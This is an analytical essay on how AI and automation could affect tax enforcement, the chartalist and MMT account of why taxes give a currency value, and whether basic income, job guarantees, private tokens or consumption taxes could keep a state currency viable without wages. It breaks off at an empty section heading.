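The share of tax administrations using AI rose from 26% in 2018 to 48% in 2023, according to OECD figures cited by Mittra and colleagues. Agrawal and Fox (2026) argue in *The Smarter State?*, a study of US state and local governments, that AI relaxes long-standing limits on what tax authorities can find out and enforce. They expect larger jurisdictions to benefit more because they have more data.

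To penalise a tax evader, an authority has to select the right case, find the evasion and secure a conviction. Its chance of success is the product of the probabilities of these steps. Mittra and colleagues expect AI to improve the first two, and there is good evidence for the first. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes research in Italy in which replacing the least productive 10% of audits with cases chosen by an algorithm raised detected evasion by 38%. In Paraguay, results for a customs algorithm suggest that officials using it would find fraud in 73% of the shipments they inspect, up from 18%, with about 70% fewer inspections. For every 100 inspections they make now, which find 18 cases, they would make about 30 and find about 22.

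Better selection of audit targets has not always produced more revenue. In Delhi, a model trained on VAT returns accurately identified companies that existed only to issue fake invoices. Mittra and colleagues put the potential gain at $15 million to $40 million a year, but collections did not rise significantly. Auditors lacked the resources to follow up, and the International Growth Centre adds that what the model learned to detect did not always match a violation officials could pursue in law. In Senegal, officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if an algorithm had chosen it, and the audits inspectors chose uncovered more evasion.

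Some tax authorities still work from paper. The Tax Policy Center's *Audits, Paperless Processing, And Revenue Tradeoffs* reports that between May and December 2025, US contractors digitised only 2.2 million of 11.9 million paper filings of three common forms, two of which employers use to report payroll taxes. Britain is buying software and also hiring people, and HMRC (2026) says its funding covers an additional 5,500 compliance staff and 2,400 debt collection staff.

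A shortage of auditors would matter less under mass automation, because machines that could do most work could presumably also prepare cases and pursue debts. That is speculation, and the law may limit how much of this work governments can automate. Mittra and colleagues call human oversight "non-negotiable" in decisions about what a taxpayer owes. Companies could also use AI to design tax shelters that almost no human employee knows about. No study has yet measured whether tax authorities or taxpayers would gain more from AI.

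## Why taxes give a currency value

Chartalists argue that an enforceable tax gives people a reason to accept the state's money. The US government does not exchange dollars for gold, but anyone who owes US tax needs dollars to pay it, so everyone else can use dollars to buy things from them.

### Money as a creature of the state

The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp gave chartalism its name and its test for what counts as money. In *The State Theory of Money*, first published in German in 1905, Knapp (1924) defined a state's money as whatever its own offices accept in payment. He did not require that the state issue the money, because banks issued banknotes. He also did not require that it be legal tender, meaning money that creditors must accept in settlement of a debt, because German Treasury notes were not legal tender. Under his definition, a coin or note is like a cloakroom ticket,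 whose material doesn't matter as long as the attendant hands over the coat. "Chartal" comes from a Latin word for such a token.

Knapp kept this theory separate from any explanation of prices. A government can decide that a note settles ten marks of tax, but that doesn't determine how much bread ten marks will buy.

Alfred Mitchell-Innes, a British diplomat, argued in *The Credit Theory of Money* (1914) that all money is a claim on whoever issued it. He wrote that the holder of a government coin can use it to cancel a debt to the government, and "it is this right and nothing else" that gives the coin value. Taxes create the debts that the coins cancel. John Maynard Keynes reviewed Mitchell-Innes's first paper on the subject and called the credit theory a "familiar fallacy", according to New Money Hub's *Alfred Mitchell-Innes and the Credit Theory of Money*. But by 1930 Keynes had adopted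 Knapp's view that the state decides what counts as money.

The economist Abba Lerner argued in *Money as a Creature of the State* (1947), which Wray quotes at length in *Money and Taxes* (1998), that people will accept a government's proposed money if the government takes it in payment of taxes. Taxpayers will want it, and other people will accept it because they know taxpayers will take it. Lerner accepted that a government cannot make something money just by declaring it so.

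Wray and other economists have developed these ideas into modern monetary theory (MMT), which also covers government spending and debt. In a critical article, *Is It Money Because It Is Redeemed in Tax Payments*, Bylund (2022) observes that policymakers take the tax argument increasingly seriously, while academic interest in MMT is limited and mostly hostile.

### From a tax to a working currency

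Suppose a government rules 100 households that trade by barter. It creates a new currency, the crown, and charges each household a yearly tax of 10 crowns, which can be paid only in crowns. The government then offers one crown for a day's work on its roads. Each household has a reason to do 10 days' work, or to sell fish or cloth to a household that has done more. Even people who owe no tax will accept crowns, because they can spend them on goods from people who do.

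The government has now got people to work in exchange for pieces of paper. If it pays 1,200 crowns for 1,200 days of work and collects 1,000 crowns in tax, it runs a deficit of 200 crowns, which households hold as savings. Wray regards government deficits as normal because people usually want to hold some money in reserve.

The government's pay rate also affects what a crown is worth. If the government paid two crowns a day and left the tax unchanged, each household could earn its tax money in five days, and a crown would buy half as much labour. The tax gives the crown value only if households face a penalty for not paying it.

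### A formal version

The economist Ross Starr made the argument precise in a 1974 paper, which Forstater (2006), in *Tax-driven money*, quotes. Starr asked how to rule out an outcome in which money is worthless. In a simplified version, let q be the quantity of goods that one unit of money buys, M the amount of money in existence and T the total tax, fixed in money. If q were zero, money would cost nothing to obtain, but taxpayers would still want at least T of it to avoid a penalty. The shortage of money would therefore be at least:

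T − M

If T is greater than M, some taxpayers cannot get enough money and will offer goods for it, so q must be above zero. Without the tax, q = 0 is possible, because if everyone expects others to refuse the money, everyone has good reason to refuse it too.

In the example, households held 1,200 crowns and owed 1,000, so they did not meet this condition. But the tax is due every year, and households can use leftover crowns to pay the next bill. A state can therefore issue more money than it collects in a year, but only up to a limit. The British economist Philip Wicksteed argued in 1910, in a passage that Forstater reprints, that taxes let a government maintain the value of a limited issue of notes but not an unlimited one.

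Historical accounts differ on how much paper money a government can issue, relative to its taxes, before the money loses value. Adam Smith thought that paper money lost value in Britain's American colonies because most of them issued far more than people could use for taxes, whereas Pennsylvania issued less and its paper kept its value. But the US senator John C. Calhoun claimed in 1837 that North Carolina had kept over $400,000 of paper in circulation at par with gold and silver for more than 20 years, on annual revenue of well under $100,000. Calhoun was campaigning for a currency of this kind, and Forstater says that the case needs further investigation.

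### Hut taxes

The standard historical example is colonial Africa, where governments charged households a fixed tax on each hut and demanded payment in money. Families that had grown their own food and had little use for the colonisers' coins now had to sell crops or work for wages, often on European farms or in mines. The tax depended on force, and when Britain imposed a hut tax in Sierra Leone in 1898, it provoked an armed revolt.

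Forstater cites evidence that some African states had done much the same before colonial rule. Emirates in what is now Nigeria collected tribute in cowrie shells, which pushed people into markets to earn them. Bornu, a state near Lake Chad, introduced a cowrie currency in the 1840s. In nineteenth-century Russia, the writer N. Flerovsky reported that taxes were the main reason peasants sought paid work.

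These cases are good evidence that a tax can make people sell labour and goods for a currency they would otherwise not need, but much weaker evidence about why money has value at all. British coins already bought goods in London, so the hut tax explains why villagers wanted shillings, but not why the merchants who paid them out valued them. The cases also do not show that people in a modern economy hold money mainly to pay tax.

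### Why the issuer would spend first

In the crown example, households could not pay any tax until the government had spent some crowns. Tcherneva, in *Whatever It Takes*, applies the same reasoning to modern states that issue their own currency, which must spend it before anyone can pay taxes with it. Forstater, drawing on work with the investor Warren Mosler, calls this state money the "vertical" part of the money supply. The state creates it by spending and destroys it by taxing, while banks create the "horizontal" part by lending.

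The sequence is similar with electronic payments. When the US government pays a contractor, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, adds to the contractor's bank's reserves, which are the balance that bank holds at the Fed. When the contractor pays tax, the Fed deducts reserves from that bank. Wray concluded in 1998 that neither taxes nor bonds finance government spending. In this account, the government sells bonds to absorb surplus reserves, which would otherwise push short-term interest rates towards zero. It could also prevent that by paying interest on the reserves.

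This description treats the government and the central bank as one body and leaves out the rules that separate them. The US Treasury needs a balance in its account at the Fed before it can pay a bill, and it fills that account with taxes and the proceeds of bond sales. The Fed can also create reserves by lending to banks, without any government spending. Even so, people can pay taxes only with money that the state or its central bank has already issued, or with bank deposits that the bank settles in such money.

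### Functional finance

If a government cannot run out of its own currency, it needs another guide to how much to tax. Lerner's *Functional Finance and the Federal Debt* (1943) proposes that governments tax only when they want people to have less money to spend, for example when people would otherwise spend enough to cause inflation. They should borrow only when they want the public to hold more bonds and less money, for example because very low interest rates would encourage too much investment. Lerner called this functional finance because it judges taxes, spending and borrowing by their effects. According to New Economic Perspectives' *MMP Blog #31* (2012), the correct deficit is the one that achieves full employment, and Lerner did not mind if the budget never balanced.

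Taxes still matter under functional finance because they free real resources for the state to use. Suppose every builder has work and the government wants 1,000 of them to build hospitals. It could outbid private customers, but that would push up wages and prices. If it instead taxed households so that they ordered fewer new kitchens, it could hire the builders who lost that work. If 1,000 suitable builders were already unemployed, the government could hire them without any new tax.

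How much a tax reduces demand therefore depends on who pays it. Wray (2025), in *MMT*, argues that a wealth tax on billionaires would do little to reduce inflation, however much it raised, because it would hardly change what they buy. A broad tax on income or consumption would reduce demand much more. By the same logic, a government in a heavily automated economy might collect huge sums from a few AI owners without freeing much of the land or electricity it needed, unless the tax also led them to build fewer data centres.

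Under functional finance, politicians should raise taxes when the economy is booming, but they have seldom been willing to. Mises Daily, published by an institute that favours free markets, points out that some of the largest US deficits occurred in boom years. Lerner later admitted that he had neglected institutional constraints and the risk of stagflation, according to Wikipedia's *Functional finance*. Stagflation combines high inflation with high unemployment, so a tax rise that reduces inflation can make unemployment worse.

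### Habit, legal tender and older money

The simplest alternative to chartalism is the view that people accept money because other people do. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nothing more is necessary. Wray recalls an economist who said he accepted dollars because he could buy ice cream with them, and never thought about taxes. Wray used to make fun of this remark but now concedes that it would resonate with 99% of the population.

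Lerner agreed that a money could gain acceptance gradually as more people used it, but argued that a government could speed this up by accepting it for taxes. Starr's model also leaves room for habit. Without a tax, money may be valuable or worthless depending on what people expect, but a large enough tax ensures that it has value. Taxes could therefore give a currency a minimum value even if habit explained most of the demand for it.

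The Austrian-school economist Ludwig von Mises made a more fundamental objection in *The Theory of Money and Credit*, calling the idea of money as a creature of the state "clearly untenable". He argued that value comes from what people in the market think a thing is worth, not from government command. This is a good argument against fixing prices by decree, but Knapp did not claim to explain prices. The argument is weaker against Innes and Lerner, because a taxpayer who needs a note to avoid a penalty has an ordinary economic reason to value it.

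Legal-tender laws have a poor record of giving money value. Several American colonies punished people who charged higher prices in paper than in silver, and Smith observed that the paper lost value anyway. Innes found that French bankers had refused to treat government money as equal to their own despite such laws. Wicksteed's explanation was that people with existing debts will want money their creditors must accept, but nobody will agree to new contracts in it.

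Chartalism fits the history of money less well. Wray dates money to at least 5,000 years ago, when Babylonian temples used it as a unit for recording debts, before any evidence of taxes or markets. Taxes therefore cannot explain how money began, although they may still explain the value of modern state currencies. Somalis also kept using the shilling after their central government collapsed in 1991, although it lost much of its value. Its survival counts against Wray's 1998 claim that money would quickly become almost worthless without effective tax collection.

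Wray has since turned against the slogan "taxes drive money", which appears in an earlier article, *Alternative Approaches to Money*. In 2025 Wray listed it among several MMT slogans, including the one about governments spending first, that contain "a kernel of truth" but do not strictly apply to the real economy. Wray objects that it encourages people to think of money as an object that passes from hand to hand, when modern money is closer to a scoreboard on which banks record debts and credits. Some supporters have also concluded from it that a government can set every price because it is the only supplier of the currency, which Wray thinks would be a mess to attempt. These criticisms weaken the slogan more than the idea that taxes create demand for a currency, since people who owe tax still need credits that the government will accept.

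### Taxes that depend on earning

A hut tax was due whether or not anyone in the hut had earned money, but people owe income tax only once they have an income. If nobody accepted dollars, nobody would earn any, so a tax on dollar earnings would create no demand for dollars.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what officials can observe. Let τ be the tax rate and Y total income measured in goods. If officials tax all income at its market value, including barter and earnings in foreign currency, the total bill in the state's own money is:

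T = τY/q

When the currency loses value, q falls and the tax bill T rises, so taxpayers need more of the currency. US law follows this principle by taxing barter at market value. But if officials can tax only what people earn in the state's currency, T shrinks as people abandon the currency, and taxes no longer support its value. Late payment also weakens this support during high inflation, because people who pay a few months late pay in money that is worth less.

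Property taxes are closer to hut taxes, because owners owe them even in a year when they earn nothing. But most tax revenue in rich countries depends on people earning or spending, so it is unclear who would need the currency if few people had wages.

### Whether revenue limits spending

Mainstream economists generally accept that a state can always make payments in a currency it issues. They still regard revenue as a constraint, because a government has to cover its spending in one of three ways:

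Spending = taxes + new borrowing + new money

A government can buy only a limited amount by issuing new money. Suppose people hold government money worth 10% of a year's output. To pay for spending worth 5% of output, the government would have to increase the money supply by half in one year. If output didn't grow, prices would tend to rise by about half too. People would then try to hold less of the money, so the next issue would buy less.

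Borrowing postpones the problem but adds interest. If US federal debt reached 175% of GDP, as CBO projects for 2056, each extra percentage point on the average interest rate would eventually cost 1.75% of GDP a year. The government could pay that interest with new money, but that would again risk inflation.

MMT economists agree that inflation limits spending but disagree about how soon the limit applies. They also argue that the central bank, not the bond market, sets the interest rate the government pays. Tcherneva cites the pandemic as evidence. In 2020 alone, the United States passed fiscal packages worth 26% of GDP and Japan 53%, and no debt auction failed.

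However, US consumer prices then rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022. Wray blames disrupted supply chains, companies that exploited their pricing power, and badly targeted spending. Economists still dispute how much each cause contributed. The US government had no trouble making the payments, but the economy could not supply everything people wanted to buy at the old prices.

The two sides also differ little on hyperinflation. Wray blames the collapse of tax collection rather than excessive money printing, but a government that cannot collect taxes will usually print money to pay its bills, so both explanations can be true of the same country.

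Even MMT economists accept that a government's freedom to spend has limits. Tcherneva notes that this freedom is much smaller for countries with foreign-currency debts or fixed exchange rates. Wray now thinks American deficits have become a problem, partly because more and more federal spending goes on interest, much of it paid abroad.

Functional finance offers some reassurance about automation. Wray argues that a government may need to cut taxes if the economy's capacity to produce grows faster than spending. If machines greatly increased output while falling wages held back household spending, a government could lose much of its tax revenue without causing inflation, as long as people still wanted its currency.

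## Who would still need the currency without wages

In an economy without wages, most households would owe little or no income tax, so taxes would give them little reason to want the state's money. They would want it because shops accepted it. Machines would run those shops for a few owners, so the currency's value would depend on why those owners wanted it.

### One circuit, with numbers

Suppose machines make everything and nobody works for pay. Each year the state gives households 100 units of its currency, and they spend it all on 100 units of goods from automated firms. The firms owe 80 in tax and keep 20 as savings. The state pays out 100 and collects 80, so its deficit of 20 equals what the firms save.

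The firms have to sell 80 units of goods to get the money for their tax. They sell the other 20 only because their owners want to hold more money, and that may not last. After four years the firms would have saved 80, enough to pay a year's tax without selling anything. They will keep adding 20 a year only if they have a use for larger balances, for example because their business is growing.

Measured in goods, the circuit balances when:

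What households can buy = tax collected + what owners add to their savings

Now suppose the tax the state collects falls to 20 because firms hide their profits or move them abroad. The firms are left with 80 but wanted to save only 20. Their owners will try to spend the other 60 on land, chips or one another's products, or will charge more for their goods because they have less use for the money. Either way, prices rise. The table assumes that the state still pays out 100 and that the tax bill rises with prices, as it would under a tax on the market value of property.

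| Tax collected, in goods | Yearly savings owners want, in goods | Price level | Goods households can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 5.0 | 20 |

Prices stay the same only if the owners are willing to save everything they no longer pay in tax. If they want to save 20, as before, prices rise to 2.5 times their old level. Larger payments wouldn't help, because giving households 250 instead of 100 would only raise prices to 6.25 times the old level.

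If the tax bill were a fixed 20 units of money, inflation would be worse. Prices would quadruple if owners still wanted to save 20 units of goods a year. If they wanted no extra savings, prices would rise without limit, because the state would issue 100 units of money each year to firms that needed only 20.

Firms might also stop accepting the currency. A firm that already has enough of it to pay its taxes can ask customers to pay in something else, such as foreign money. Tcherneva (2007), in *What Are the Relative Macroeconomic Merits and Environmental Impacts*, gives the example of Russia in the late 1990s, where the government failed to collect income and corporate taxes and people turned to stronger foreign currencies. Russia also had a debt crisis and low oil prices at the time, so the example fits the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of taxes.

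Demand for the currency in this economy therefore comes to rest on enforceable taxes on AI owners.

### Why owners would sell to people with nothing to offer

On his economics blog, heteconomist, Peter Cooper reached a similar result without numbers. *Taxes as an Inducement to Supply Real Output* describes an economy in which privately owned machines produce everything without labour. The owners consume what they like and trade with one another, but have no profit motive for selling to anyone else. Non-owners get only what charity provides.

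Cooper's remedy is a tax that the owners owe whether or not they earn anything. The government could pay out the same total as the tax in a basic income for everyone, and the owners would have to sell goods to non-owners to get the money for their tax. Alternatively, the government could spend that total on the owners' goods and give them away.

In both versions the owners supply goods at zero profit. Cooper takes this from Marx's theory that only labour creates new value. heteconomist's *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* gives a numerical example in which a fully robotic sector still earns a 25% return, but only because competition redistributes profit from another sector that employs people. If no sector employed anyone, there would be no profit to redistribute.

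Few economists outside the Marxian tradition accept this theory, and a company with the only good site for a data centre could presumably charge more than its costs with or without staff. But the argument about tax doesn't depend on the theory, because it requires only that non-owners have nothing else the owners want and that the state can make the owners pay.

A state with that much power could also demand the goods directly. Cooper accepts this but suggests that money might survive as a way for people to show which goods they want. Without it, officials who requisitioned bread and shoes would have to guess how much of each people needed.

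### Which taxes would support the currency

A head tax, which charges each person a fixed sum, supports a currency better than an income tax because people owe it, like a hut tax, whether or not they earn. But *Currency Viability In a Pure Income Tax Regime With a Basic Income* (Cooper, heteconomist, 2013) argues that an income tax still creates demand for the currency, because people cannot "live on air" and most have to earn.

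A basic income weakens that pressure, since people can live on the payment. If everyone were content with it, an income tax would no longer give anyone a reason to work for the currency. But Cooper expects most people to want more than any realistic basic income. He cites research in Argentina in which poor people said they would rather have a job than an income without one. He concludes that some level of basic income is compatible with a viable currency, but doesn't estimate that level.

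That reassurance suits today's economy better than an automated one, because it assumes that people who want more money can earn it by working. In the circuit above, the basic income that the state can pay at stable prices is limited to what the owners pay in tax plus what they choose to save.

Full automation also makes income tax a weaker support for the currency. Workers who stop earning soon run out of food, but owners whose machines supplied all their needs could stop selling for money, owe no income tax and live as well as before. VAT has the same weakness, because a firm owes it only when it makes a sale. These taxes could raise a lot of revenue as long as owners chose to trade in the currency, but they wouldn't give owners a reason to. In practice few owners would be self-sufficient. A chipmaker would still have to buy electricity, and would probably use the state's money if its suppliers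 did.

A property tax avoids the problem. If a data centre is worth 1,000 and the tax rate is 8%, the owner needs 80 every year even if the data centre sells nothing. A head tax would work less well here than it did in colonial Africa. If the state paid everyone 100 and charged everyone 30, households would have 70 to spend, and the owners would owe too little to matter. A tax that companies paid in newly issued shares would create no demand for the currency.

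### Basic income and job guarantees

Many MMT economists would rather issue money through a job guarantee, under which the government offers work at a fixed wage to anyone who wants it. Tcherneva argues that a currency's value depends on what people must do to obtain it. If the government pays $20,000 for 2,000 hours of work, a dollar is worth six minutes of labour. A basic income requires nothing in return, so Tcherneva expects the currency's value to "ultimately tend to zero".

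The decline would begin in the labour market, where a basic income of $20,000 would lead many people in jobs that pay about that much to quit. Output and tax revenue would fall, employers would raise wages to attract workers back, and prices would rise too. The basic income would then buy less, and if the government raised it to compensate, more people would quit.

Under a job guarantee, the government would hire people whom private firms laid off in a recession and lose them when firms recruited in a boom. Its spending would therefore rise and fall at the right times. In *Buffer stocks and price stability*, Mitchell calls the guarantee's fixed wage an "inflation anchor", a role that unemployment plays under current policy.

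Automation undermines both the case against basic income and the case for the job guarantee. If machines do the work, output doesn't fall when people quit. Households in the circuit received 100 without working, and prices stayed stable while the state took 80 back from the owners.

In Tcherneva's account, the job guarantee stabilises prices because labour goes into producing every other good. If bread took only land, energy and machines to make, a fixed wage of $10 an hour would have little effect on its price. Private firms also would not hire people away from the programme in a boom, so it would never shrink. The programme would then issue money in the same way as a basic income, except that people would have to attend to be paid.

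Tcherneva's warning would still apply to some extent under partial automation. If hospitals needed human nurses and a generous basic income led many nurses to quit, the cost of care would rise.

Mitchell, another MMT economist, defends the job guarantee on wider grounds in *Is there a case for a basic income guarantee*. Mitchell calls a basic income "surrender" and argues that society can redefine productive work, and that governments can restrict how firms use robots, much as they banned child labour and set speed limits. These are reasons to value work and regulate technology, but they don't show that a job guarantee would keep prices stable once few firms needed workers. Mitchell also relies on the view that machines cannot do tasks that people understand only tacitly, but recent AI can do more of these tasks.

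In an earlier part of the same series, Mitchell objected that basic income "lacks any coherent inflation control". But a government could control inflation by adjusting the payment. Lerner himself favoured a basic income, which he called a social dividend, and suggested varying it to steady the economy. Cutting the only income that most households had would be harsh, so a government would probably do better to reduce inflation by raising property taxes on owners.

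The cost of replacing wages is a more serious objection. Mitchell (2026), in *AI is is fast becoming another control tool of capitalism*, warns that if every company replaces its workers, they will destroy the demand for their own products. Mitchell has seen no credible proposal for a basic income large enough to make up for the lost wages. Pay and benefits equal about half of US GDP, so replacing them in full would cost that much. Unless owners saved much of the money, the state would have to tax them well above the 34% of GDP that the average OECD country now collects for all purposes.

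Evidence on these schemes is thin. The University of Bath's *Universal basic income and macro models* describes a simulation in which a basic income led to neither inflation nor devaluation. It first put spare capacity to use and then encouraged investment. In a further run, newly created state money replaced the labour income people had lost to automation. But the model lacked a detailed account of money flows and balances, which its supporters propose to add, so it is weak evidence on whether owners would keep accepting the money.

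### Whether abundance would prevent inflation

On 17 April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called for a "universal high income" paid by federal cheques. He argued that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would increase output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply" (The Washington Times, 2026). *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) reports that he made the case again in June.

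Musk is right that more output tends to lower prices, as even Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepts. But AI will not increase the supply of everything equally.

Suppose households spend half their income on machine-made goods and half on rent for homes in good locations. Machines then make ten times as many goods, the number of homes stays the same, and federal cheques double everyone's income. If households still divide their spending equally, the price of goods falls by 80% and rents double. At the old prices, output has grown 5.5 times while money has only doubled, so Musk's condition holds. Yet the cost of what households used to buy has risen by 10%:

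½ × 0.2 + ½ × 2 = 1.1

Musk could reply that these households are much richer than before, and that a price index based on what they now buy would fall. Both points are correct, but neither makes a better-located home easier to get. If households had all the goods they wanted and spent three quarters of their income on rent, rents would triple.

Ikeuchi, in *Economics in the Age of AI*, lists land, location, natural environments, energy and rare metals among the things that would stay scarce in a fully automated society, along with status and political influence. Location would limit the supply of penthouses, for example. When asked how everyone could afford one, Musk answered that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Robots could build more towers, but they could not put them all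 in the same part of Manhattan or give each one a view over the others.

Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) lists shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, transformers, water and gallium, a metal of which China refines about 99%. Some of these shortages may be temporary, since factories could eventually make more turbines and transformers. Compute may remain scarce for longer, because better models make each chip more useful. An H100, a widely used AI chip, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, as the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Owners with more money than they needed for tax could therefore spend it bidding up the price of chips and power.

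People may also keep paying for human work because a human does it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to such work. Imas described an experiment to Patel in which people paid more for a unique art print by a person than for one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, but the price of the AI print did not change. This is evidence that people value human work, but not that they would spend a large share of their income on it. Trammell expects most of the extra spending to go to new machine-made products, as it has in the past. If Imas is right, many people will still earn money and owe tax on it, so many more people than the AI owners will need the currency.

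Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long supported basic income, thinks Musk's forecast is possible but calls it "wishful thinking". In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he expects that governments will need well-targeted taxes to contain inflation. He estimates that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would have a net cost of 2.67% of GDP, after subtracting what people pay back in tax, down from over 9% half a century ago. Without wages, far fewer households would pay anything back, so the net cost would be much closer to the full amount of the cheques.

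### Stablecoins, AI agents and compute credits

By August 2026 cryptocurrency advocates had begun citing Musk's argument to support their own cause, according to *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026). A private currency could compete with the state's for the owners' savings, and it could do more damage where the tax system is weaker. If the owners in the circuit stopped saving in state money altogether, prices would rise by a quarter with 80 in enforceable tax, and to five times their original level with only 20.

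The most successful private currencies so far are stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Roughly $300 billion of them were in circulation by late 2025. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires issuers to back each dollar token with a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets. Demand for these tokens is therefore demand for dollars and US government debt. The tokens are a greater threat to weaker currencies than to the dollar, because they let people in other countries save and trade in dollars without an American bank account.

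Stablecoins also suit AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and can buy things for their owners. In May 2025 the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a system that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins. Some researchers want a separate currency for such payments. *RSDM* (2026) argues that existing stablecoins, Bitcoin and tokens backed by precious metals are all unsuitable for trade between machines, and proposes a token that holders could exchange for physical assets. The proposed token has no record of use. Ikeuchi suggests that agents may weigh quality, delivery time and environmental impact directly instead of relying on price alone. If they became good enough at arranging swaps, they might need much less money of any kind.

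However agents pay one another, their owners will still owe tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) points out that an agent has no legal capacity or tax residence, so a government has to tax the people or companies behind it. Suppose a company's agents earn $100 million worth of private tokens and the company owes $20 million in tax. It must sell enough tokens to raise $20 million, even if it never uses dollars for anything else.

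Credits for compute may be the strongest potential rival, because almost every business would want compute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a "universal basic compute", according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*. If recipients could sell their allowances, these might begin to circulate as money. But the issuer could fail or change how much compute each credit bought. Tcherneva cites the economist Hyman Minsky's point that anyone can create money but the challenge is to get it accepted. An AI company can offer customers compute in return for its credits, but it cannot penalise people who never acquire any.

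A government could give up this advantage by accepting other currencies for taxes, but that alone wouldn't make people use them. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and let people pay taxes with it, but most kept using US dollars, which the government also accepted. In early 2025, under an agreement with the IMF, it stopped requiring businesses to accept bitcoin and restricted tax payments to dollars. Taxes create a need for a particular currency only if taxpayers cannot pay with something they already have. If a state accepted compute credits at face value, the largest AI companies could pay their taxes with credits they had issued themselves.

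## Taxing consumption and AI output

Consumption taxes may do little to support the currency, but Korinek and Lockwood make them the main source of revenue in the post-labour stage because these taxes take a share of existing wealth without discouraging saving.

### What a consumption tax falls on

Suppose a tax adds 25% to the price of everything. Someone with $100 can now buy goods that cost $80 before tax, just as if the government had taken 20% of the money first. In general, a constant consumption tax of τ has the same effect as a tax on wages, and on the wealth people own when the tax begins, at a rate of:

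τ/(1 + τ)

A consumption tax doesn't penalise saving. If it takes 20% of what people spend and savings earn 5% a year, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today or $84 worth next year, so waiting still earns 5%. A 20% tax on investment returns would reduce that to 4%. After 30 years, each dollar saved would have grown to $3.24 instead of $4.32 and would buy 25% less. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that taxes the normal return can always make some people better off and nobody worse off by replacing that tax with a higher consumption tax and adjusting the tax on wages.

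When nobody earns wages, a consumption tax is in effect a tax on initial wealth. At a rate of 25%, an owner with $10 billion of AI shares could buy only $8 billion of goods. A direct 20% levy on the shares would do the same, but many people would call it expropriation, and owners might fear that the government would repeat it. A consumption tax only partly avoids this problem because, as Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge, an unexpected increase in the rate is an implicit levy on existing wealth.

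A levy on wealth also raises money at once, whereas a consumption tax raises it only when people spend. If the owner of the $10 billion bought $10 million of goods a year, the state would receive $2.5 million a year. It would collect most of the tax only when the owner or the heirs spent the rest, and might never collect it if they kept the shares to control the company.

### How high the rate would have to be

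Korinek and Lockwood give a rough example for the United States, where taxes raise about 25% of GDP and consumption is about two thirds of income. To replace every existing tax with a single tax on consumption, the rate would have to be:

0.25 ÷ (2/3) = 37.5%

Because the tax is added to the price, it would make up 27% of what people paid at the till. A flat tax on personal income, which is about 80% of GDP, would need a rate of 31% to raise the same amount. For comparison, the highest standard VAT rate in the European Union is Hungary's 27%, and Hungary also has other taxes. A state that raised 34% of GDP, the OECD average, would need a consumption tax of 51% if consumption were also two thirds of its output.

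This example assumes that people pay the tax out of their own incomes. In a post-labour economy, many people might have only what the state paid them, and a state gains nothing by taxing its own payments. Suppose output is 100 and all of it belongs to owners, who invest 33 and consume 20. The other 47 is for everyone else and for public services. The state has to get those 47 from the owners, so the tax on their consumption would have to be:

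47 ÷ 20 = 235%

People living on state payments would face the same high prices, so the state would have to raise their payments to match. If the owners consumed only 10 and invested 43, the tax rate would have to be 470%.

In theory, such rates are not a problem. Korinek and Lockwood show that in an economy without labour, raising the consumption tax and sharing out the proceeds brings everyone's consumption closer to equality without distorting decisions to save, however high the rate. But they also show that if the rate has a practical ceiling, the government should tax the normal return on capital too. With a ceiling of 50%, the consumption tax in the example would raise only 10 of the 47 units from owners.

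### Evasion, housework and poorer households

Unlike a business, a final customer gains nothing by asking for a VAT invoice. At a 37.5% rate, a householder and a builder who agreed on cash for a $1,000 repair would split $375 of evaded tax. Rich owners could also have their companies buy houses and jets for the owners' private use and present them as business purchases.

People can legally avoid a consumption tax by doing things for themselves. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, the tax raises the price of a dishwasher but doesn't apply to the time spent washing dishes by hand, so some people will do work that a machine would do better. The economic loss from such distortions rises roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a 37.5% tax would cause about 14 times as much loss as a 10% tax.

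Governments could reduce the damage by charging higher rates on goods that people use in time-consuming activities, or alongside things that are hard to tax. Economists mostly advise against this today because it makes taxes more complicated for little gain. Korinek and Lockwood expect the gain to grow if consumption taxes rise and governments no longer have to worry about discouraging work.

A flat consumption tax also takes a larger share of income from poorer households, because they save less. At 37.5%, a household that earned $20,000 and spent all of it would pay $5,455, or 27% of its income. One that earned $500,000 and spent $200,000 would pay 11%.

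Korinek and Lockwood therefore combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone. A payment of $7,500 to each household would let the poorer one buy as much as it could without the tax, and would reduce the richer one's net tax to about 9% of income. If the payments cost 10% of GDP, the American tax rate would rise from 37.5% to 52.5%.

Another remedy is a progressive consumption tax. *Taxing times*, from the British think tank IPPR (the Institute for Public Policy Research), proposed one for Britain in August 2026. *Tax in the UK*, from the economic research institute NIESR, explains that each person would be taxed on their income minus what they save and a tax-free allowance, at a rate that can rise with spending.

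This tax could take much more from an owner who lived lavishly. But officials would need to know what everyone earned and saved, which would be harder without employers' reports. They would also have to count loans as income, or owners could borrow against their shares and spend the money tax-free.

### Taxing the sale of AI services

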